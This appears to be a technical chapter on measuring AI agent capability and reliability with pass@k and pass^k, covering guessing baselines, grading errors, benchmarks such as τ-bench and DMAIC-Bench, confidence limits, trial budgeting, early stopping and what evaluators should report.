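A pass@k score can overstate capability even when it is estimated correctly. If a task has four answer options, a system that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 94%. *INFUSER* (2026) therefore leaves pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k comparisons.

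Questions without listed options can also be easy to guess, because the answers to many mathematics problems come from a fairly small set of common values. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with a baseline that submits the k most common answers in the benchmark's training data, without using the question. On 128 problems from MATH, 1,000 of these guesses included the right answer 73% of the time.

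Llama-3-70B had a pass@1000 of 97% on the same problems. A mixed strategy that used ten of the model's answers and 990 common ones reached 91%, so most of the benefit of extra sampling did not require the model. But guessing alone missed 27% of the problems, and the model solved all but 3 of those 27 percentage points, which is clear evidence of ability beyond guessing.

The Pythia models, which are weaker, however, all did worse than the guessing baseline, although their pass@k rose substantially with more samples. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions from Pythia-12B that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine of them. But Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Whether a rare success reflects real ability therefore depends on the model and the task.

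On a set of factual questions, guessing even beat repeated sampling at large k, partly because the guessing baseline never repeats an answer, while a model may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times. This makes the baseline hard for a model to beat, but it is still a fair test of the claim that high coverage shows knowledge.

*Beyond Pass@k* argues that pass@k confounds capability with chance at large k, because it approaches 1 on any task where the correct answer has a nonzero probability. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for a similar reason. But random guessing among four options has a pass@32 of 99.99%, so a smaller k doesn't solve the problem when there are few possible answers. Reporting the guessing baseline at the same k is more informative, as is using tasks such as programs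 and proofs, where a random guess almost never works.

### When graders accept wrong answers

The effect of grading errors grows with k. If a grader independently accepts 1% of failed trials, a system with p = 0 has a measured pass@100 of 63%. The combinatorial estimator doesn't correct for this, because it assumes the grades are correct.

The 63% figure holds only if wrong answers are equally likely to pass on every task. If the grader accepts half the wrong answers on 2% of the tasks and none on the others, its average error rate is still 1%, but the measured pass@100 is only 2%. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the overall error rate and which tasks have weak graders.

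A small audit of the grader isn't enough. If the grader correctly rejects all of 299 answers known to be wrong, the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate is still 1%. At that rate, a model with no real successes would have an expected measured pass@100 of 63%. At large k, examining the accepted trials is usually more efficient, starting with tasks that have only one or two successes. There are few such trials, and removing one false success can change a task from solved to unsolved.

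In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false acceptance on coding benchmarks. They used the original HumanEval tests as the grader and the much larger HumanEval+ test set to check which accepted programs were correct. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, MBPP.

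Tests that accept wrong programs limit what a user can gain by generating programs until one passes. If 1% of a model's programs are correct and the tests accept 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted programs will be correct, however many the user generates. Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

Extra attempts can even make the results worse. Models tend to solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so answers accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of accepted answers are wrong. In one experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and a wrong program that passed the tests a value of −4. The best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. With a large enough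 penalty for wrong programs that passed, it was best not to use the model at all.

### When best-of-k is usable capability

The pass@k metric suits a user who can recognise a success. If only the evaluator has the answer key, a student with 1,000 different answers to a MATH problem can't tell which, if any, is correct, so a 97% pass@1000 is no use to them.

For dangerous capabilities, best-of-k is a reasonable measure of what attackers could do when they can tell whether an attempt worked, as someone trying to take over a network usually can. It is less suitable when checking a result takes expertise or equipment the attacker lacks, because each wrong answer then wastes time and money.

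The user also has to be able to keep trying after a failure. AISI notes that its network exercises had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in ten such attempts is 0.97. But if each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out, the chance of success is only 0.46, even with unlimited attempts.

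## Judging claims about repeated-trial reliability

A developer who says an agent can work unsupervised is making a claim about pass^k, because nobody will be there to discard the failed attempts. A few successes in a row are weak support for such a claim. But a low pass^k can have causes other than an inconsistent agent.

### How τ-bench measures reliability

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k, gives an agent tools for reading and changing a company's database, along with a policy document that sets out the company's rules. A second language model plays the customer. It follows hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want, and writes new messages in every trial. Yao and colleagues created 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline.

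In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The rules allow the return or the exchange but not both, so she asks how much money each would save and chooses the one that saves more. The trial passes only if the final database shows exactly the correct return and the agent's messages include both amounts. The grader doesn't check how the agent reached that result.

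This check works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues repeatedly revised the customer's instructions after watching GPT-4 Turbo attempt the tasks. They also ran that model at least 40 times on every shop task and examined the tasks with very low success rates. These steps can catch faulty instructions, but not a grader that accepts wrong results.

In the main τ-bench experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between trials probably came from the customer's wording. Here pass^k measures whether the agent can handle the same request k times when the customer phrases it differently each time.

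### Reading the 2024 result

GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of trials on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Although the model is now old, the result is still a good example of how to read a pass^8 score.

If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. If it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its pass^8 would have been 61.2%. The actual score was nearly 25%, so failures were concentrated in some tasks, but the model was also inconsistent on many of them. Random variation can't explain the gap between this score and 2%, because with 115 tasks, a pass^8 of 25% has a standard error of at most about 4 points.

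Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks is easier to debug and deploy safely than one that fails unpredictably. A company using the first kind of agent could give it the kinds of request it handles reliably and leave the rest to staff. But a benchmark's pass^8 doesn't show which tasks the agent does reliably, and finding out takes many more trials per task.

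### Inconsistent or consistently wrong

Pass^k is low both when an agent succeeds only some of the time and when it never succeeds. Comparing pass^k with pass@k helps tell these cases apart.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 data-analysis tasks modelled on industrial quality projects. In many tasks, the agent has to stop or change course when an intermediate check shows that the next analysis would be invalid. For example, it shouldn't calculate how well a process meets its specification if the process is unstable. A trial succeeds only if every such decision is correct. With three trials per task, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% across the models, and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

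The table compares two of these models with an agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report OSWorld results for ten trials per task.

| System and benchmark | Trials per task | At least one success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, OSWorld | 10 | about 78% | about 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, DMAIC-Bench | 3 | 37% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, DMAIC-Bench | 3 | 33% | 29% |

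Over ten trials per task, the agent on OSWorld had both successes and failures on about 42% of the tasks. Over three trials per task, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 4 of its 97 tasks and failed every trial on 65. These figures aren't directly comparable, because more trials give more chances for a mixed result. But GLM-5.3-Flash also had three trials per task, and it had mixed results on 17 tasks.

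Astra's low pass^3 therefore mostly reflects tasks it gets wrong every time. The models' errors on DMAIC-Bench were often systematic too. Peng and colleagues looked at 272 decisions where an agent had correctly reported the values showing that it should stop or change course. In 201 of them, the agent still ran an analysis that those values ruled out. Making such an agent more consistent would not raise its pass^3 much, since it already repeats the same mistake.

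### What the 2026 studies could resolve

Small differences in pass^3 on DMAIC-Bench are not significant. Astra passed 28 tasks in all three trials, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 23. The p-value from the exact version of McNemar's test would be lowest if Astra's 28 tasks included all 23 of Fable's, and even then it would be 0.0625.

Astra's pass^3 has a standard error of 4.6 points if we treat the 97 tasks as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the tasks come from only 15 industrial cases. Peng and colleagues resample whole cases to calculate intervals for their main results. In their simulations with 12 to 15 cases, nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only about 91% or 92% of the time.

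The three-trial comparisons on OSWorld have more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's net loss of 20 reliable tasks lowered its pass^3 by 5.5 points, which implies roughly 360 tasks. With that many tasks, the standard error of a single pass^3 score is at most 2.6 points. Paired tests can therefore detect changes of about five points, but three trials still provide very little information about any one task.

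Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work, and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. A pass^5 score could have a standard error of up to 4 points on GAIA and 10 points on the airline tasks. If two models' results aren't paired by task, their scores might need to differ by 27 points on the airline tasks for the difference to be significant.

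Their main measure of repeatability is outcome consistency, the average of (2c/n − 1)² over tasks. It is 1 when all trials of a task agree and close to 0 when they are evenly split. Putting the true p in place of c/n and expanding the square gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2).

Because the researchers use the observed rate c/n, their estimate has the same upward bias as the plug-in pass^2. With five trials, the gap between the estimate and 1 averages only four fifths of the true gap. If every task had p = 0.5, the true value would be 0 but the estimate would average 0.2. Using the combinatorial estimate of pass^2 in the formula removes the bias.

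A task that always fails counts as perfectly consistent, though it scores zero on pass^k. This may be one reason smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, so changes in it can't be read as changes in pass^k. They also tested only one agent set-up per benchmark. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, which they acknowledge may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to perform well.

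### What an unbroken run of successes shows

If an agent succeeds in all n trials of a task, the method used for an unbroken run of failures gives a one-sided 95% lower limit on p of 0.05^(1/n). For eight trials the limit is 0.69, so an agent that fails almost a third of the time could still succeed in all eight.

If all n trials of a task succeed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on pass^k is 0.05^(k/n). This limit is always 0.05 when k equals n, so eight straight successes show only that pass^8 is at least 0.05, with 95% confidence.

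| Successes, with no failures | Lower limit on p | Lower limit on pass^8 | Lower limit on pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.0003 | below 0.0001 |
| 8 | 0.688 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.302 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.963 | 0.741 | 0.473 |
| 228 | 0.987 | 0.900 | 0.769 |
| 569 | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.900 |

To show that pass^k is at least 0.9 on one task, an evaluator needs about 28.4 × k consecutive successes, or 228 for pass^8. Allowing one failure raises the total to 361 trials. The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance, because starting with 228 trials and extending the run only after a failure gives the agent two chances to pass, which raises the risk of approving an unreliable agent above 5%.

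As with failures, results from many similar tasks are stronger evidence about the average task. If an agent succeeds in all eight trials on each of 100 tasks, we can be 95% confident that, for the population of tasks, pass^8 is at least 97% and pass^80 is at least 74%.

### What identical trials miss

The limits above assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Even a long run of trials can miss outages like those in the earlier server example. If an agent never makes a mistake but a service it needs is down on 5% of days, 228 trials in one afternoon have a 95% chance of all succeeding. A user who needs the agent on eight different days has only a 66% chance of eight successes. Spreading the trials over many days would reveal the problem.

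A shared setting can mislead in the same way, because every trial has the same prompt, tool version and data format. DMAIC-Bench's standard instructions don't tell the agent that stopping early can count as finishing the job. Peng and colleagues added a paragraph saying so and compared the two versions on 32 tasks, with three trials each. With the added paragraph, Astra's accuracy rose from 21% to 70% on decisions where it should stop or change course, and fell from 81% to 70% on decisions where it should continue. Under the standard instructions, Astra's results had differed between trials on only 4% of the tasks, so repeating the same prompt would not have shown how much the paragraph mattered. The same paragraph had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

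Users also phrase the same request in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task and compared the agents' accuracy on the original and reworded versions. Some models lost substantially more accuracy than others. Most models coped well when the researchers injected errors such as failed tool calls, or changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces. The researchers point out that these tests cover only some of the changes an agent will meet in practice.

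The robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If a rewording has no effect, the cap means noise can lower the score but not raise it. With both accuracies around 70% and standard errors of 3 points, the score would average about 0.98 rather than 1.

An evaluator can include this variation in pass^k by drawing a new phrasing for every trial, so that p becomes the chance of success on a randomly phrased request. τ-bench does something similar with its simulated customers. The OSWorld experiment in which cosmetic desktop changes lowered Claude's pass^3 used the same idea, grouping one run on the original desktop with two runs on altered ones.

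Removing randomness does not necessarily make an agent reliable. A deterministic agent in an unchanging environment gives the same result every time, so its pass^k equals its pass^1 for every k, but a small change in the environment could still turn every success into a failure.

Repeatability is hard to achieve in practice. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran three smaller models at temperature 0 with inference software designed to avoid numerical differences between runs. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. For all three models, pass^3 was still well below pass^1, so other sources of variation remained.

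### When graders reject correct results

Grading errors matter more as k grows. A grader that independently rejects 2% of successful trials limits even a perfect agent to a measured pass^8 of 0.85.

If the false-rejection rate f is the same on every task and the grader never accepts a failure, the measured pass^k is (1 − f)^k times the true one, so dividing by that factor corrects the score. For example, a measured pass^8 of 60% with f = 2% becomes 71%. The correction is sensitive to f, and the same score would become 65% with f = 1% and 77% with f = 3%. Even if the grader accepts all of 149 results known to be correct, the 95% upper limit on f is 2%.

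The correction is wrong when false rejections are concentrated in a few faulty tasks, as they often are. If the grader rejects every correct result on 2% of the tasks and none on the others, a perfect agent scores 98% for any k.

τ-bench had faults of this kind. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed conversations on the shop tasks and found that faulty customer instructions had caused four of them, which they then fixed. The airline tasks had more serious problems. According to Rabanser and colleagues, a 2025 review by Cuadron and others found errors in 24 of the 50, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 were impossible to pass, a perfect agent's pass^k would be 52% for any k. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26, on which accuracy was significantly higher.

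Tasks with one failure in n trials are a good place to look for false rejections, because overturning that failure changes the task's classification from unreliable to reliable. The evaluator should also read a sample of the successes to avoid correcting errors in only one direction.

People sometimes disagree about what should count as a failure. The DMAIC-Bench grader fails any trial in which the agent runs a forbidden analysis, even if the final report doesn't rely on it. Peng and colleagues asked certified quality experts to review a sample of decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course. The automatic grader counted 17% of them as correct, while the experts accepted 50%. The experts' more lenient rule suits someone who will only read the report and doesn't need to know whether the agent followed procedure.

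### Choosing k

Pass^k falls as k grows for any agent that isn't perfectly consistent, so a common objection is that a critic can make almost any agent look bad by choosing a large k. An agent with p = 0.99 has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%.

The value of k should be the number of uses that must all succeed. If a company runs the same job every night and one failure in a month would be unacceptable, k is 30. For a shop that handles 10,000 requests and can tolerate some failures, mean accuracy better predicts how many complaints it will get. Yao and colleagues use pass^1 as their main score for comparing agents and plot pass^k over a range of k to show consistency.

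Rabanser and colleagues argue that high accuracy ensures reliability only when it is nearly perfect. They are replying to another objection, that an accurate enough agent will be reliable anyway, so reliability need not be measured separately. The limits on pass^k support their reply. With a mean accuracy of 99%, pass^8 must be between 92% and 99%, so measuring it adds little. With GPT-4o's accuracy of 61.2%, pass^8 could be anywhere from 2% to 61.2%. Even high accuracy is less informative when k is larger, since an agent with 99% accuracy can have a pass^100 anywhere from 37% to 99%.

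Pass^k also counts all failures equally, however severe. Rabanser and colleagues describe two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents. If their success rates also match on each task, they have the same pass^k, even though users would not consider them equally reliable.

One solution is to calculate a second pass^k that counts only serious failures. Suppose an agent fails in 5% of trials and causes serious harm in 0.2%. Its chance of completing 30 uses without any failure is 21%, but its chance of completing them without serious harm is 94%. An evaluator would need 853 trials with no serious failure just to show that the second figure is at least 90%.

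Finally, reliability may matter for the whole process around the agent rather than for a single attempt. On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told Kimi 2.5 when it had failed and let it retry up to five times. Counting each series of retries as one trial, they found that Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. With feedback about what had gone wrong, it reached 63.4%. The benchmark's own grader detected the failures, so a company could expect similar gains only if it had a similarly good check.

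## Choosing the number of tasks and trials, and what to report

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide how many tasks to run and how often to repeat each one. The best split depends on what the score is for, so it helps to plan in this order:

1. Fix the target and k. The score can describe these exact tasks, a wider population or individual tasks, and k should match the number of attempts in real use.
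2. Decide whether the set of tasks can change. Some benchmarks are fixed by convention, and good new tasks can be expensive to write.
3. Guess how the success probability p varies across tasks, using a small pilot or an older system's results.
4. Compute the standard error for each combination of tasks and trials that the budget allows.
5. Choose the combination with the smallest standard error, and check that it is small enough for the decision at hand.

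The combinatorial estimator requires n, the number of trials per task, to be at least k, however many tasks there are.

### Dividing 400 trials

Suppose an evaluator can run 400 trials and wants to estimate pass^4 for a population of tasks. The agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds with probability p = 0.7 per trial on the other half. The true pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.7⁴, or 0.620. The table shows how much of each design's standard error, in percentage points, comes from the choice of tasks and how much comes from trial noise. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares.

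| Tasks | Trials per task | Choice of tasks | Trial noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 80 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 16 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 8.0 |

Adding tasks reduces the standard error more than adding trials here, because the tasks differ so much. Going from 100 tasks to 25 doubles the error from the choice of tasks, while the extra trials on each task barely reduce the noise. Even unlimited trials on 50 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.4 points, which is larger than the error from four trials on each of 100 tasks.

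The result can reverse if the tasks are very similar. If every task had p = 0.7, 50 tasks with 8 trials each would have a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for 100 tasks with 4 trials each. The gain comes from pooling eight trials of one task, as described earlier. Mean accuracy (k = 1) doesn't benefit from this pooling, so the best design for estimating it over a population of tasks is always one trial on each of as many tasks as possible.

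The table also leaves out the cost of writing and checking each new task. If that cost equals the cost of eight trials, 4 and 8 trials per task are equally good in this example, and if it is higher, 8 is better.

Evaluators shouldn't pay for extra trials by cutting each one short, because a lower limit on time or computing changes p.

### Fixed benchmarks and single tasks

If the benchmark is fixed, the only way to reduce the error is to run more trials, because adding tasks would change the quantity being estimated. For a fixed set of 50 tasks, half with p = 1 and half with p = 0.7, the standard error of pass^4 is 4.3 points with 4 trials per task, 2.5 with 8, 1.7 with 16 and 1.1 with 32.

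Only more trials per task will help when the evaluator also needs to know about particular tasks, for example to decide which requests an agent can handle alone. An agent with p = 0.7 on a task passes all four trials 24% of the time. In the design with 100 tasks, about 12 of the 50 unreliable tasks would look perfectly reliable. With 50 tasks and 8 trials, only one or two of the 25 unreliable tasks would. The second design is worse for estimating the population average but much better for finding unreliable tasks.

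### Using a pilot

A pilot with at least 2k trials per task is enough to predict the population standard error of pass^k for any n. The evaluator first estimates pass^k, pass^(k+1) and so on up to pass^(2k) from the pilot, then calculates:

```
V = sum over r from 0 to k of
        C(k, r) * C(n - k, k - r) / C(n, k) * pass^(2k - r)
    minus (pass^k) squared

population standard error = sqrt(V / N)
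```

This combines the trial noise and the differences between tasks. It comes from averaging, over tasks, the overlap formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive for a single task. They also cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Unbiased pass@k and pass^k evaluation with fewer rollouts*, on the uncertainty of both metrics. For pass@k, the evaluator can use the same code with successes and failures swapped.

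When n equals k, V is pass^k × (1 − pass^k). In the example this is 0.620 × 0.380 = 0.236, so with 100 tasks the standard error is √(0.236/100), or 4.9 points. For n = 8 the evaluator also needs pass^5 to pass^8, which are 0.584, 0.559, 0.541 and 0.529. V is then 0.177, and with 50 tasks the standard error is 5.9 points.

A pilot of 20 tasks with 8 trials each would use 160 trials of a 400-trial budget and still give rough estimates. Per-task counts from an older version of the system may be just as useful and require no new trials. Either way, repeating the calculation with a few different guesses would show whether the preferred design changes.

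An evaluator without pilot data can plan for the worst case. Each task's estimate lies between 0 and 1, so for either metric the population standard error is at most about 0.5/√N. For 100 tasks that is 5 points, only slightly more than in the example. The 95% interval is then roughly ±10 points, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. An evaluator who needs to detect a 3-point improvement should therefore check, before spending the budget, whether the planned number of tasks is large enough.

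Sometimes k is too large to estimate pass^k directly with the trials available. Estimating pass^60 directly with 400 trials would allow only six tasks, with a standard error of up to 20 points. The alternative is to run more tasks with fewer trials each and fit a model of how p varies across tasks. For pass^60, Tironi and colleagues found that their fitted model needed about 10 trials per task to match the plug-in estimator with roughly 30.

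### Stopping at the first success or failure

The designs above fix n in advance. Stopping early can save many trials, but it changes which estimates are valid.

Suppose an evaluator repeats each task until it succeeds, then divides the number of successes by the number of trials. If a task's true success rate is p = 0.2, the first trial succeeds 20% of the time and gives an estimate of 1. The first success comes on the second trial 16% of the time, for an estimate of 0.5, and on the third 12.8% of the time, for an estimate of 0.33. The average over all possible outcomes is about 0.40, twice the true rate. In general, the average estimate is −p × ln(p) / (1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a task with p = 0.05, it is about 0.16.

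Dividing all successes by all trials across the benchmark still gives a biased estimate of the mean success rate. If half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the hard tasks use nine times as many trials as the easy ones, so the estimate is about 0.18, while the true mean is 0.5.

However, stopping at the first success does give a valid estimate of pass@m, where m is the most trials the evaluator will run on any task. The evaluator records 1 if any trial succeeds and 0 otherwise. Trials after the first success can't change this score, so the evaluator can skip them. With p = 0.2 and m = 10, this takes an average of 4.5 trials per task instead of 10.

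Stopping at the first failure likewise saves trials when estimating pass^m, because the evaluator records 1 only if all m trials succeed. In the 400-trial example, a task with p = 0.7 would take an average of 2.5 trials instead of 4, and the average across the whole benchmark would be 3.3. The same 400 trials would then cover about 120 tasks, reducing the standard error from 4.9 to 4.4 points. The evaluator should choose the number of tasks in advance and keep some trials in reserve, because the total number used will vary.

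Stopping at the first success saves trials but loses information about everything else. The only unbiased estimate of p is then the result of the first trial, 1 or 0. An unbiased estimate of pass^2 also exists, but it is absurd. It is 1 if the first trial succeeds, −1 if the first fails and the second succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Its average is p − (1 − p)p = p².

The rule that k can't exceed n doesn't apply when the number of trials has no cap. Tamás Lengyel proved that a function of p has an unbiased estimate based on the number of trials needed to get the first success exactly when the function is analytic at p = 1, meaning that a power series around that point represents it. Both metrics meet this condition for every k. But a task with p = 0 would run forever, so real evaluations need a cap.

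### Stopping at a fixed number of successes

An evaluator can learn more about p by continuing to a fixed number of successes s, with s of at least 2. If the last of these successes comes on trial T, the unbiased estimate of p is

(s − 1) / (T − 1).

For example, if the third success comes on trial 10, the estimate is 2/9, or 0.22, not 3/10. The last trial is always a success under this rule, so counting it would make the estimate too high.

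The result of the first trial is an unbiased estimate of p. Given T, the first T − 1 trials contain exactly s − 1 successes, and every order of those results is equally likely, so the first trial was a success with probability (s − 1)/(T − 1). Replacing the first result with this probability keeps the average at p, which makes the formula unbiased, and reduces the variance.

The same argument works for both metrics when k is at most s − 1. The evaluator drops the last trial and applies the combinatorial formulas to the other T − 1 trials. In the example, the remaining nine trials include two successes, so the pass^2 estimate is 1/36.

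On average, reaching s successes takes s/p trials, so hard tasks need many. An evaluator can cap the trials at m and estimate p as c/m for any task that reaches the cap with c < s successes. The estimate remains unbiased if every task follows the same rule. *Unbiased estimate for 1/p* (Gupta, 1967) cites a 1946 paper by Girshick, Mosteller and Savage on unbiased estimates under such rules.

Other adaptive designs need their own analysis. If an evaluator gives extra trials to unsolved tasks, a fitted model is safer than the combinatorial formula. An ordinary significance test is invalid if the evaluator stops the comparison as soon as one system is significantly better. If two systems are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, a false positive occurs about 14% of the time. Sequential tests avoid this by accounting for the repeated checks.

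### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, an open-source tool that stops sampling when further trials would add little precision. As Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop*, the tool tracks a credible interval (a Bayesian range that contains the success rate with a stated probability) for each task and each group of tasks. It stops sampling a task or group when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. The tasks need to run in random order, or the early results might come mostly from easy ones.

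Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten planned trials per task. It would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%, and by between 59% and 84% in the three settings with pass-or-fail grades. The scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.6 percentage points. Savings this large are plausible because trials after the first few add little to an estimate of mean accuracy. AISI acknowledges that the savings would be smaller if fewer trials had been planned.

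For pass-or-fail grades, though, the tool targets the mean success rate, and a precise estimate of p can still leave pass^k very uncertain. An interval for p from 0.925 to 0.975 is only 5 percentage points wide but corresponds to a pass^20 from 21% to 60%. Early stopping can also leave tasks with fewer than k trials, and the combinatorial estimator can't be used for those tasks.

Rare successes pose another problem for pass@k. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. The nine main tests didn't trigger this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately. AISI suggests first replaying the tool on a completed evaluation, then running it in a "shadow mode" that only records when it would have stopped. An evaluator can use the same replay to check how early stopping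 would have changed pass@k or pass^k.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a pass@k or pass^k score:

- The number of tasks, N, and how the evaluator chose them.
- The number of trials per task, n, and the stopping rule if n varied.
- The value of k and the reason for choosing it.
- The estimator. Li and colleagues state that they report the plug-in pass^k because the combinatorial estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. Those zeros are needed to make the average unbiased, so this is a weak reason, but stating the choice tells readers that the scores are probably too high.
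- The target, either these exact tasks or a wider population.
- An interval that matches the target, and how the evaluator calculated it.
- The success count for each task. With these counts, readers can recompute both metrics for every k up to n and compare two systems task by task.
- The settings, including the model version, prompt, tools, sampling settings, limits and grader. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 (a limit on which tokens the model can pick), and confirms that the models it compares had the same tasks, prompts, interaction budgets and number of trials.
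- Any trials that the evaluator excluded, replaced or counted as failures because they didn't finish, and the rule for doing so.
- A label on any figure for k above n. Singh and Singh propose separating direct estimates, ranges that hold without a model, and forecasts that depend on one. In a chart in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling*, Kazdan and colleagues shade the values of k that the trials can estimate directly and leave the extrapolated ones white.

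Milletarì and Kundu also recommend reporting mean accuracy, pass@k and pass^k together, with enough detail on individual tasks to show where a new version got worse.

### One result reported twice

Suppose a company tests a support agent and publishes this sentence:

> Our agent achieves 65% reliability at k = 4 and 52% at k = 30 on a benchmark of 100 customer requests.

A reader can't tell how many trials the company ran, how it calculated the scores or how uncertain they are. A better report of the same evaluation would be:

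> We ran the agent 8 times on each of 100 requests, drawn at random from last quarter's tickets. We chose k = 4 because a typical customer makes the same request about four times a year. We estimated pass^4 at 61.6% with the combinatorial estimator. The 95% interval (estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) is 53% to 70% for requests of this kind, and 58% to 66% for these exact 100. Mean accuracy was 79.6% and pass@4 was 92.1%. The agent succeeded all 8 times on 52 requests, 7 times on 14, 6 times on 10, 5 times on 6, 4 times on 4, 3 times on 3, twice on 3, once on 2 and never on 6. The appendix lists the count for each request, along with the model version, prompt, tools, temperature, time limit and grader. Under rules we set in advance, we counted 17 timeouts as failures and reran 11 trials interrupted by a failure of our own network. We did not estimate pass^30, because it would need at least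 30 trials per request. A 95% bound that assumes no statistical model is 4% to 62% for requests of this kind.

The counts show that the first version went wrong by using plug-in estimates for both figures. Its estimate for k = 4 is 3 percentage points above the combinatorial estimate, and its estimate for k = 30 is only slightly higher than the share of requests with eight successes in eight trials.
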